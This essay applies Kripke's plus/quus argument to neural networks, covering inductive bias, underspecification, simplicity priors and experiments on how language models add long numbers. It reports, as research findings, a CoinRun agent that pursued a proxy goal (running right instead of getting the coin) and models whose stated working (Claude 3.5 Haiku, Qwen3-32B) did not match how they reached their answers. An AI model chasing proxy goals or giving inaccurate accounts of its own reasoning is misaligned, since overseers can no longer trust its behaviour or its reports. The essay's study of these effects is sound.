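Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the experiment with a network whose 25 weights connected each of the five input digits to each of the five output digits. They trained it on the 16 even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested it on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs with different random starting weights, it copied all the even numbers correctly but only 12% of the odd ones.

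Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last digit of every training number is 0, so the five weights that lead from it never change. An odd number makes those weights affect the output for the first time, while they still have their random starting values. To copy 00011 correctly, the weight from the last input digit to the last output digit must be large enough for the output to count as a 1, and the other four must be small enough not to flip any other digit. Random values seldom meet both conditions.

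If all five weights had started at 0, or if weight decay had shrunk them to 0, the network would have turned 00011 into 00010. It would have followed the rule "copy the number, but make the last digit 0", which fits all 16 training examples as well as copying does. So the penalty that turned B into an adder would make this network worse at copying.

Mitchell and Bowers then trained a convolutional network, which uses the same few weights at every position. In the simplest version, each output digit depends on the input digit at the same position and that digit's two neighbours, so all five positions share three weights. The training examples contain plenty of 1s in the first four positions, and from them the network learns a weight of about 1 for the digit at the same position and about 0 for its neighbours. It applies the same weights at the last position, where the training examples never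 contain a 1. This network copied every odd number correctly. It had the same training examples as the other network but could compute fewer functions, and it could not copy the first four digits while always making the last one 0.

Kunihiko Fukushima had used shared weights to recognise images by 1980, almost two decades before the problem was posed. Mitchell and Bowers argue that people, too, manage the task only because they bring to it the idea that a digit is still the same digit when it moves to another position, though they don't claim that human brains use shared weights. If the task were to turn "!h\*7@" into "8j?:y", with arbitrary symbols in a scrambled order, people would also struggle with a symbol they hadn't seen.

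The right bias also depends on the task. In another experiment by Marcus, seven-month-old infants heard syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and could then tell that pattern from the pattern in "ga ti ti" when both used new syllables. Sharing weights across positions doesn't help a network do this, so Mitchell and Bowers had to share them across syllables instead. In each case they knew the structure of the task and built it in. This fits Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view that many learning methods take two inputs, the data and the user's assumptions, and that we can justify such a method only relative to those assumptions.

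### Equal scores, different answers

A network with 25 weights might be unrepresentative. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether chance has similar effects in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same BERT weights and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer that turned BERT's output into an answer.

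The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, and any two copies gave the same verdict on about 93% of them. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs designed to catch those that took the shortcut of assuming a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on pairs like this one ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

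So a copy that scored 0% had almost certainly learned the shortcut, which the training examples had not ruled out. Even the best copy did only modestly better than guessing, so the results don't show that any copy learned grammar properly. Still, the copies seem to differ in more than their scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who measured how the error changes between one copy's weights and another's. Sorting the copies by their scores on the trick pairs gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by whether a path of consistently low error connected their weights. Gradient descent moves in small steps that reduce the error, so a copy that has settled in one group is unlikely to cross into the other.

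D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on new examples of the kind used in training. They begin with a simple model of an epidemic, in which early case numbers determine only how fast the disease is spreading. Early cases grow by about 10% a day if each patient is infectious for one day on average and infects 1.1 people a day, but also if each is infectious for 100 days on average and infects 0.11 people a day. At the peak, however, about 0.4% of the population is infected in the first case and 69% in the second. When they fitted such a model to early cases by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the initial value they chose for how long patients stay infectious.

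They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the seed for the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not predict its score on the pixelated ones.

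The effect was uneven. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, it was 0.2. But two copies chosen at random gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, against 16% of the ordinary ones, so similar scores can hide very different answers. (Part of that gap arises because the copies make more mistakes on ObjectNet, and there are many ways to be wrong.)

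D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones in which the training examples actively favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in some photographs, and a network that learned to look for ink did better on those photographs than one that looked only at skin. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not correct that network. With underspecification, a network that follows the intended rule can do as well in training as any other, and whether training produces it is partly luck.

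### The agent that ran to the right

Underspecification can also affect what goal a system appears to pursue. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play the game by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

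"Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, much as plus and quus give the same answers below 57. A success rate alone might not have revealed the difference between them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. The trained network's character would run past the coin and keep jumping against the right-hand wall.

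When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin around in more of the training levels, the network learned to go for the coin more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the network go for coins anywhere in the level, including the other four-fifths, where it had never seen one. The new examples ruled out "run to the right", but not "get the coin if it is in the rightmost fifth, and otherwise run to the right". Inductive bias has to explain why the network didn't learn that second rule.

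### A preference for simple functions

One explanation is that the odd rule is more complicated. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that neural networks favour simple functions even before training begins. They studied functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. That is few enough for the researchers to compare the functions a network finds with all the alternatives.

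Researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, they listed its 128 outputs in order and calculated how far the list could be compressed, using a method related to the one behind zip files. A function that always returns 0 is very simple on this measure, while one whose outputs are set by 128 coin tosses is very complex. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, because many more settings of the weights produce them.

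The strength of the preference matters a great deal because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. At 10 extra bits there are about 1,000 times as many, so each has to be about 1,000 times less probable to keep the complex functions from being more probable in total than the simple ones. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this drop in probability in ordinary networks. When they drew the starting weights from a much wider range, the preference weakened. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that wasn't enough to make up for the number of complex ones.

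They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples, and choosing among them at random gives results no better than guessing. The network with the stronger preference for simple functions made far fewer errors when the function to be learned was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems. The preference helps only because many of the functions people want networks to learn are fairly simple.

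Larger fully connected networks, trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, showed the same pattern. The evidence for these is less direct, because Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate all the probabilities. They say their aim is to explain why networks handle new cases sensibly at all, not why some do it better than others. They also say that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds. Their results don't imply that a large language model will always find the simplest rule.

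The simplest rule isn't always the one we want, either. Running to the right, for example, is arguably simpler than finding a coin. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits its examples. It has to learn to return the first digit of a four-digit binary number. If it sees only the eight numbers from 0000 to 0111, the right output is 0 every time, so it will probably pick the function "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight numbers. If a coin toss decides whether each number is used for training, the learner will probably find the right function. Marcus's even numbers and the sums of numbers below 57 also leave out a whole class of cases. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, because they are likely to rest on superficial features of the training examples.

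### Does simplicity answer the sceptic?

Kripke thinks it misunderstands the sceptic to say that a speaker means plus because plus seems simpler than quus. Simplicity, in his view, only helps us choose between hypotheses, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about the speaker that could make "she meant plus" true. Similarly, it is simpler to suppose that Hamlet ate bread before his duel than that he ate roast peacock, but there is still no fact about what he ate.

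Mingard and colleagues' results concern simplicity as a cause, so they don't help with this. A preference for simple functions can explain why a network gives sums for numbers it wasn't trained on, and perhaps something similar in people's brains explains why most pupils continue "+2" in the same way. These explanations show how a learner acquired its dispositions, but not whether those dispositions amount to meaning plus, or what the right answer is in cases they don't cover. If someone sets B's weights by hand, B outputs 112 for 68 and 57, however simple addition may be.

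David Lewis thought that some distinctions belong to nature itself, and in 1983 this led him to the stronger claim that something like simplicity is part of what makes it true that she means plus. He called a property natural to the extent that the things that have it really are alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural, green is less so, and grue is less natural still. Adding is not perfectly natural either, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Lewis held that the correct interpretation of someone's words is the one that assigns the most natural meanings, among those that fit how she uses them, so that if her use fits both plus and quus, she means plus.

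On Lewis's view, a speaker means plus partly because plus is the most natural candidate. Naturalness helps make it true that she means plus, rather than being evidence for some further fact about what she meant, so the view avoids Kripke's reply.

Lewis's appeal to naturalness faces several objections. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and properties such as charge, which figure in laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about knowledge, since a speaker knows straight away that 125 fits what she means by "+", without first working out which function is the most natural fit for her past answers. This isn't decisive, because people could recognize water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. But Lewis still has to explain why speakers are usually good authorities on what they mean if part of what settles it lies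 outside them. The encyclopedia also mentions the complaint that his view gives the speaker too small a part in determining what her words mean.

Another difficulty is that what counts as simple seems to depend on the language we use to describe things. Goodman made this point about grue. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before time t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. We find "grue" and "bleen" complicated because we have to mention a time to define them. Someone who grew up with those words would find "green" complicated for the same reason, since they would have to define it as applying to things examined before t if they are grue, and to all other things if they are bleen.

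The same is true of the two networks in the table. If the basic quantities are whole numbers and their excesses over 56, A's function needs fewer nonzero weights than B's. If the basic quantities are capped numbers and excesses, B's function needs fewer. (Quus itself isn't quite symmetrical with plus in this way, because anyone who knows only that the answer is 5 has lost the information needed to recover the sum. The sceptic would have to add a partner function that gives 5 for small numbers and the sum for large ones.)

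Mathematicians have a partial answer in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. This length depends on the programming language, but changing languages never changes it by more than the length of a program that translates between them. If the translators between two languages are 1,000 bits long, switching languages can't reverse the order of two functions whose complexities differ by more than 2,000 bits. But the definition of quus is only a line or so longer than that of plus, so switching languages can easily reverse their order. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can matter a good deal for short descriptions. They say the problem disappears in larger examples if we use "natural" reference machines, but they don't say what makes a machine natural.

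None of this is a problem if simplicity is treated as a cause. A network's architecture determines which functions are simple for it, just as the choice between whole and capped numbers determined where weight decay would lead. Engineers can identify those functions by experiment, as Mingard and colleagues did, and needn't ask whether a different measure of simplicity would be more correct. Lewis has to answer that question, because he needs one ranking that holds for every speaker, including any who find quus simpler than plus. He has to say that those speakers are mistaken about which function really goes on in the same way.

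## Have language models learned addition?

Addition is a convenient test of what a network has learned because everyone who means plus by "+" agrees on how to go on with larger numbers. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that a finite history of use doesn't determine a rule, so a good score on a finite test doesn't show that a model has acquired one. They think the results of their experiments support this argument.

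### Short sums in training, longer sums in the test

The researchers trained several open models, with up to 7 billion weights, on 50,000 sums each, using numbers of at most n digits. They then tested the models on numbers of up to n digits and on slightly longer ones, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right.

| Model and form of input | Longest numbers in training | Score up to that length | 1 or 2 digits more | 3 or 4 digits more |
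|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra numerical signals | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, position markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

When sums were written as plain text, Qwen3-0.6B got about three in four right for numbers of up to 20 digits and none right for numbers of 21 or 22 digits. The position markers in the last row show each digit's place in its number, so the model can match units with units and tens with tens. They contain no information about carrying. Barman and colleagues describe the markers as an inductive bias and think this bias accounts for most of the result in that row.

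Models sometimes failed on longer numbers even when the digits were lined up. In another experiment, three even smaller models received the numbers already split into columns. They scored at least 99% on numbers of up to six digits, about 59% on numbers of seven or eight, and under 2% on numbers of nine or ten.

### What the largest models score

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models in use in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

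Newer models do much better when they have enough tokens to reason. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several on 31 October 2026, with reasoning set to high and up to 32,768 tokens for each reply. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
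| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

These scores need some care, because Mohsenvand was comparing the models with a system of his own. He also ran each problem only once, so a difference of one or two answers means little. He doesn't say whether the models had calculators or other tools. The improvement since 2025 may also come partly from the prompt, because the task is easier for a model that can write out its working than for one that must give only the answer.

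Many failures at 1,000 digits occurred because the model ran out of tokens before completing an answer. This happened in 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18 failures and 8 of Gemini 4 Argon's 11. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave complete answers that looked like their correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

Consistency, as well as accuracy, is a sign that a model has learned a rule for addition. Two numbers have the same sum whatever their order and whatever symbols stand for the digits. In 2025 Yang Yan and colleagues found that models sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A, and that their accuracy collapsed when other symbols replaced the digits. The second result is harder to interpret, because a person who adds fluently would also struggle for a while if 7 were written as Y.

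### Does a collapse mean the rule was never there?

Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule for addition to add longer numbers correctly too, or at worst to become gradually less reliable as memory and precision run out. They think a sudden collapse in accuracy is evidence that the system learned something else.

People also become gradually less reliable as sums get longer. A careful person who gets 999 columns in 1,000 right would complete about 99% of 10-digit sums correctly, 90% of 100-digit sums and 37% of 1,000-digit sums. Nobody would conclude that she doesn't know how to add. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than she would at 1,000 digits, getting 19 out of 20 sums right.

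Bie and colleagues found that some models' mistakes look like slips of this kind. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it needs to know whether a 1 will arrive from the right before it has written the digits there. For 348 + 257, the tens digits add up to 9, and only the carry from the units turns this into 10. A model that misses the carry starts its answer with 5 instead of 6. Mistakes in such borderline columns were the most common kind for Claude Opus 4.1. If a model errs on each borderline column independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

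(1 − p)ⁿ

and for several models this formula came close to the pattern of errors.

A constant rate of slips can't explain Qwen3-0.6B's results with plain text. If slips had caused its mistakes on numbers of up to 20 digits, it would still have got more than half of the 22-digit sums right, but it got none. Its accuracy did collapse, but that can also happen when a model carries correctly and misreads the numbers. For example, if a model has to add 6,812 and 5,734 but shifts the first number one place to the left, it adds 68,120 and 5,734 and gets 73,854 instead of 12,546.

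Bie and colleagues found many answers that fit a shift like this, and such shifts were the main kind of mistake for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did better when the numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left, so other lengths leave a token of one or two digits at the end. If a pupil had trouble only when the last group of digits was short, a teacher would suspect his reading of the numbers before his grasp of addition.

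Longer sums test both whether a model can represent longer numerals and whether it can apply the procedure to them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) trained a set of extra weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that reads numbers digit by digit, on 25,600 sums of numbers with up to 12 digits. The model then scored 91.5% on numbers up to that length, 13% on numbers with 13 to 20 digits and 0% on those with 21 to 30. Separately, he had an AI agent write new components for the same model by setting their weights directly instead of training them. Five versions made this way got every test sum right, up to 30 digits.

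So the model takes in 30-digit numbers well enough for them to be added correctly, and the collapse after training wasn't inevitable. But much of what the agent wrote finds the right digits for each column, and the trained version may have had the part that adds but lacked the part that finds the digits.

Barman and colleagues also report a case in which a model wrote the right formula but often failed to calculate with it. They gave Qwen3-32B word problems and asked it to write the solution with letters in place of the numbers, then apply its formula to new numbers. It wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. Of these 191, it got 181 right with ordinary quantities but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. It would be odd to blame the additional errors on choosing the wrong calculation, since the model had already written down the right one.

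### A rule in the prompt

We can tell the rule to a model that might lack it. Barman and colleagues put the school method of adding column by column into the prompt. They asked the model to record, after each column, the digits still to be added, the carry and the answer so far.

Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right with this prompt and 39% of 35-digit sums. This decline is close to what slips would produce. A model that gets 90% of five-digit sums right gets about 98% of columns right, and at that rate it would get 48% of 35-digit sums right. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%, well below the 25% that the same calculation gives.

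But Qwen3-32B hardly ever followed the procedure. For 55,900 + 40,560, it put a 0 in front of the answer at every step, whatever the digits were. Its final record came to 100,000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its last recorded step. It wrote the correct carry in 49.4% of steps, about as often as it would have by always writing 0. According to the paper's main text, the model recorded every step correctly for 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. This seems to conflict with the appendix, which reports no correct execution even under looser scoring.

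So the model's correct answers conformed to the supplied rule, but something else in the network produced them. Including the rule in the prompt still improved accuracy. At 35 digits, the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked for the answer alone and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way. Written steps can therefore improve a model's answers without describing how it reached them.

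### Clock faces inside the network

To find out what produces the sums, researchers have to look at the numbers passed between the layers. The best understood case is addition modulo some number, where counting starts again at 0 on reaching that number, much as on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

The last digit of an ordinary sum works like a clock with ten hours. Each digit is an angle, in steps of 36 degrees, and adding two digits means adding their angles. For 68 + 57:

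1. The digit 8 is at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees and the digit 7 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees.
2. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees more.
3. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 125.

A network doesn't need to store the angles themselves. It can store the cosine and sine of each, which give the position of the clock hand, and combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

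cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Here the formula gives 0.309 × (−0.309) − (−0.951) × (−0.951) = −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine, which is 0. The network then scores each digit by how close its position is to this point. The digit 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, and the digit 0, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

The scores of the neighbouring digits, 4 and 6, are too close to the score of 5. A second clock, on which each digit moves the hand three times as far, separates them, because 4 and 6 score −0.31 there. When the scores from the two clocks are added together, 5 scores 2 and its neighbours score only 0.5 each.

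Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small network trained to add modulo 113 used several clocks in this way. Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. Later that year, "The Clock and the Pizza" found that networks trained on the same kind of task can also learn a different method, which starts from the point halfway between the two hands. The method a network learned depended on details of its architecture and training.

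Addition modulo 113 resembles quus. It agrees with ordinary addition when the sum is below 113 and starts again from 0 at 113, so 68 and 57 give 12. But there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so anyone can test such a network on all of them, which leaves no unobserved cases.

### From the last digit to the whole sum

Language models add numbers of any size, so a ten-hour clock can't fully explain how they do it. According to Barman and colleagues, recent work by Tianyi Zhou, Sheridan Feucht and others suggests that language models often represent a number by several remainders, such as those left after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each remainder is a position on a clock of a different size.

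A remainder doesn't determine how big the number is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that one set of components estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. For 68 + 57, suppose the estimate is 122. The closest number ending in 5 is 125, which is the correct sum. If the estimate were 119, the same method would give 115, which is also the answer of the woman who forgets to carry.

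When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this description from people's explanations of sums. Like Qwen3-32B, the model gave a correct answer but an inaccurate account of how it had reached it.

This method works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. That is feasible for two-digit numbers but gets harder as the numbers get longer, and no estimate of a 1,000-digit sum will be that precise. A model that does well on such sums has to work through them in pieces.

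Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues describe the components as a "bag of heuristics". In Bie and colleagues' summary, a sum activates several separate, individually flawed mechanisms, each of which makes the right answer somewhat more likely. For example, one neuron might favour answers between 110 and 130 and another might favour answers that end in 5, so 125 would get support from both. Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama models on sums short enough for the answer to be a single token, so we can't infer from the finding how a model adds 100-digit numbers when it has space to reason.

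The contrast Barman and colleagues draw between such heuristics and a general algorithm is less sharp than it sounds, because school addition also consists of many small facts, such as that 8 and 7 make 15, which pupils learn one by one. It counts as a general method because those facts and the order in which pupils apply them cover every pair of numbers. Whether a model's heuristics amount to addition likewise depends on how they combine and which cases they leave out.

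Feucht and colleagues concluded in 2026 that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. On this account, to find the month four months after November, the model first calculates 11 + 4 = 15 and then converts 15 to March, rather than counting around a clock with twelve positions. If so, the model applies what it has learned about addition to questions that aren't written as sums.

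A better internal representation doesn't necessarily lead to better sums. Barman and colleagues tried to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activations just before the model answered. They succeeded 12.7% of the time after plain training, little better than guessing, and 84.8% of the time after training with extra numerical signals. Yet the second version's accuracy at addition also collapsed on longer numbers, from 98% within its training range to 27% with one or two more digits and 0.1% with three or four more.

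### A perfect record that isn't addition

The components that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote are easier to understand than learned ones, because the agent designed them. In one version, some components measure the length of the two numbers, and others use it to fetch the two digits for the column that the model is about to write. The next components compute whether a 1 is carried from the column to the right. The last ones add any carried 1 to the two digits and write the last digit of that column's total.

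The network computes the carry into a column from the columns to its right, much as a person would when checking a single digit of a long sum. A person can continue past any run of columns that add up to 9, but the network can use only a fixed number of columns.

The agent wrote ten versions, five for each of two models. It could run them only on numbers of up to 12 digits, and for longer numbers it saw only a percentage score for each length. It revised one version after seeing scores of 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24. Rivadeneira Quintero then gave each version 3,000 new sums with numbers of up to 30 digits, and all ten versions got every sum right. But according to the agent's own reports, every version can fail when enough columns in a row each add up to 9. The number needed ranges from five to eight, depending on the version.

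Suppose a network computes each digit of a sum using only that digit's column and the five columns to its right. In 4,444,445 + 5,555,555, the units make 10 and each of the other six columns makes 9, so the carry travels all the way to the left and the correct sum is 10,000,000. For the leftmost column, the five columns in range all make 9, and the units column, where the carry starts, is out of range. The network therefore leaves the 9 there and outputs 9,000,000.

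Random tests seldom include such cases. A run of at least five 9s turns up in about one in 4,000 random sums of 30-digit numbers, and a run of at least eight in about one in 5 million. Like quus, the functions that these networks compute agree with addition on every test sum and differ from it elsewhere. In this case the test results were not enough to identify the function, but anyone who read the design could find out where it departs from addition.

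Networks can also learn functions like this through training. *NCPU* (2026) describes small networks that learned to add binary numbers short enough that every pair could be tested. Of the 13 networks for four-digit binary numbers, 11 were right on all 256 pairs, and the other two were wrong on one pair each. Testing 100 pairs at random would have missed a single faulty pair 61% of the time.

### When a finite test covers every length

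Nobody can test every pair of whole numbers, but a finite test is enough in one situation. Mohsenvand built a system that adds in single steps, as Warren's account of a speaker's dispositions suggests. An ordinary program lays out the two numbers in columns and shows a small language model a picture of one column at a time, containing two digits and a carry, any of which may be blank. The model outputs the result for that column, and the program moves on to the next.

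The model was right on all 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures, and its output at each step depends only on the picture. The system therefore gives the correct sum for numbers of any length, provided the program lays out the columns properly and the computer works.

This guarantee depends on the model not receiving its earlier steps as input. A language model that writes out its working does receive them, and Mohsenvand proves that in this case, for any finite set of tests, there is a possible model that passes them all and goes wrong later.

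His example is a model that has to keep repeating the same answer and can read everything it has written. Suppose the right answer always has a score of 1, while at step i the wrong answer has a score of

(4i + 8) / (2i + 41)

At step 10 this is 48/61, and at step 16 it is 72/73, so the model is still right. At step 17 it is 76/75, and the model is wrong from then on. Replacing 41 with a larger number delays the first mistake. Someone could work out exactly where that mistake comes from the formula, but not from a record of correct answers alone.

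The proof establishes that testing longer and longer sums and stopping at some point can't show that a model has no such flaw. It doesn't imply that GPT-6.1 Sol or any other real model has one.

### Do these experiments bear on the sceptic's argument?

Barman and colleagues write that a model that has only learned patterns in its training data will collapse on longer inputs "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But Kripke's argument doesn't imply this, since his sceptic can agree that a speaker will keep giving correct sums for the rest of her life.

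No test score can count for or against the skeptic. If a model correctly added every pair of numbers of up to 1,000 digits, he would propose that it computes a function that differs from addition at 1,001 digits. If a model fails at 21 digits, as Qwen3-0.6B did, the failure shows that it gives wrong sums, but this doesn't support the skeptic, because he raises the same doubt about people who add correctly.

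Even Mohsenvand's guarantee leaves the sceptic's question open. It establishes what the system will output for numbers of any length, as long as everything works. But "right on all 242 pictures" means that the outputs match a table, and Mohsenvand chose the table's entries out of a wish for a machine that adds. The sceptic will ask what made that a wish for addition rather than quaddition.

Barman and colleagues think that a system needs abstraction and recursion, not just a history of use, to mean a general rule. Abstraction replaces particular numbers with variables, and recursion applies a procedure to its own results. These abilities are worth testing, and their tests reveal differences between models that ordinary scores don't show. For instance, Qwen3-8B solved almost as many of the word problems directly as Qwen3-32B (90.2% against 91.6%), but was much worse at writing a formula and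 applying it to new numbers (72.0% against 86.9%).

Neither ability answers the sceptic. Barman and colleagues reject an appeal to dispositions because we can always ask how someone knows that she has a disposition to add rather than to quadd. The same question arises for their own proposal, because the sceptic can reinterpret the variables in a formula and the steps of a procedure, as he did with "for all x" and "count".

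The experiments reduce underdetermination, because each new test rules out some functions as descriptions of what a system does. Before anyone tested Qwen3-0.6B on 21-digit numbers, its answers were compatible with the view that it adds numbers of any length but sometimes makes mistakes. The 21-digit results ruled that out. Examining the weights can rule out many more functions at once. The sceptic already allowed for both kinds of evidence, since he let the speaker consult every fact about her behaviour and her brain.

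## Does the mechanism inside a system settle which rule it follows?

Two pupils can write the same list of even numbers, one by adding two each time and the other by doubling 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their answers can't show which method each pupil used, but what goes on in their heads might. So it makes sense to look for the rule among the causes of the answers.

By 1990 the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies had worked out a version of this idea for what they called tacit knowledge, in which people follow rules they can't state, such as rules of grammar. W. V. Quine had asked in 1970 what could show that one set of grammatical rules guides a speaker, if many sets fit everything she says and she can't state any of them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) presents Davies's account as an answer to Quine and applies it to language models.

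### A shared component

Two machines that add whole numbers below 100 can give identical outputs, and so both conform to the rule for addition, but work differently inside. One is a lookup table with a separate entry for each of the 10,000 pairs. The other adds column by column, using the 200 single steps of school addition. In the second machine, the component that turns 8 and 7 into 15 helps produce many different answers. Davies calls such a component a causal common factor, and he thinks a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if it has a causal common factor for the cases that the rule groups together.

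The two machines differ in how many answers change when one part is damaged. Changing the table's entry for 68 and 57 to 124 changes one answer, while changing the second machine's step for 8 and 7, with nothing carried in, from 15 to 14 changes 155. The second machine then gives, for example, 124 for 68 + 57, 44 for 18 + 27 and 147 for 82 + 75.

A system can have a common factor for one pattern and lack one for another, so we have to ask about each rule separately. The damaged machine still gives 125 for 57 + 68 because it has a separate step for 7 and 8. Before the damage, its answers conformed to the rule that the order of the numbers makes no difference, but no component was responsible for that.

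Davies adds two conditions. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, and inputs that belong together must share some physical feature that activates the common factor. He thought neural networks fail the second condition. The activity that represents "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the activity that represents it in "a cup of coffee", so there is no shared feature to activate the common factor.

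### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding replies that the feature needn't be identical in every case. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity can be enough to send related inputs through the same component, and that experimenters can check whether it does.

Her main evidence is a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores facts. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which piece brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered the weights in one such layer so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". In most cases the model also gave the new answer to paraphrases, while its answers about other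 things stayed the same. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only the original sentence.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers identified by the tracing, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. GPT-J, the model Budding discusses, is also an early one. Still, the results count against the idea that it had only memorised separate sentences.

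Experiments can show that a system uses a shared component, but they provide less evidence about which rule that component follows. A component that handles every paraphrase Meng and colleagues tried might fail when those paraphrases appear in an untested kind of prompt. Evans and Davies can distinguish a common cause from many separate causes, but someone still has to describe what the common cause does, and that description will also cover unobserved cases.

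### One gate, two functions

Davies assumes that inputs and outputs already have meanings, but what a component computes depends on those meanings. For example, suppose an electronic component has two input wires and one output wire, each at either a high or a low voltage, and its output is high only if both inputs are high. The table shows what it computes if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, and what it computes if we reverse the labels.

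| Input voltages | Output voltage | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
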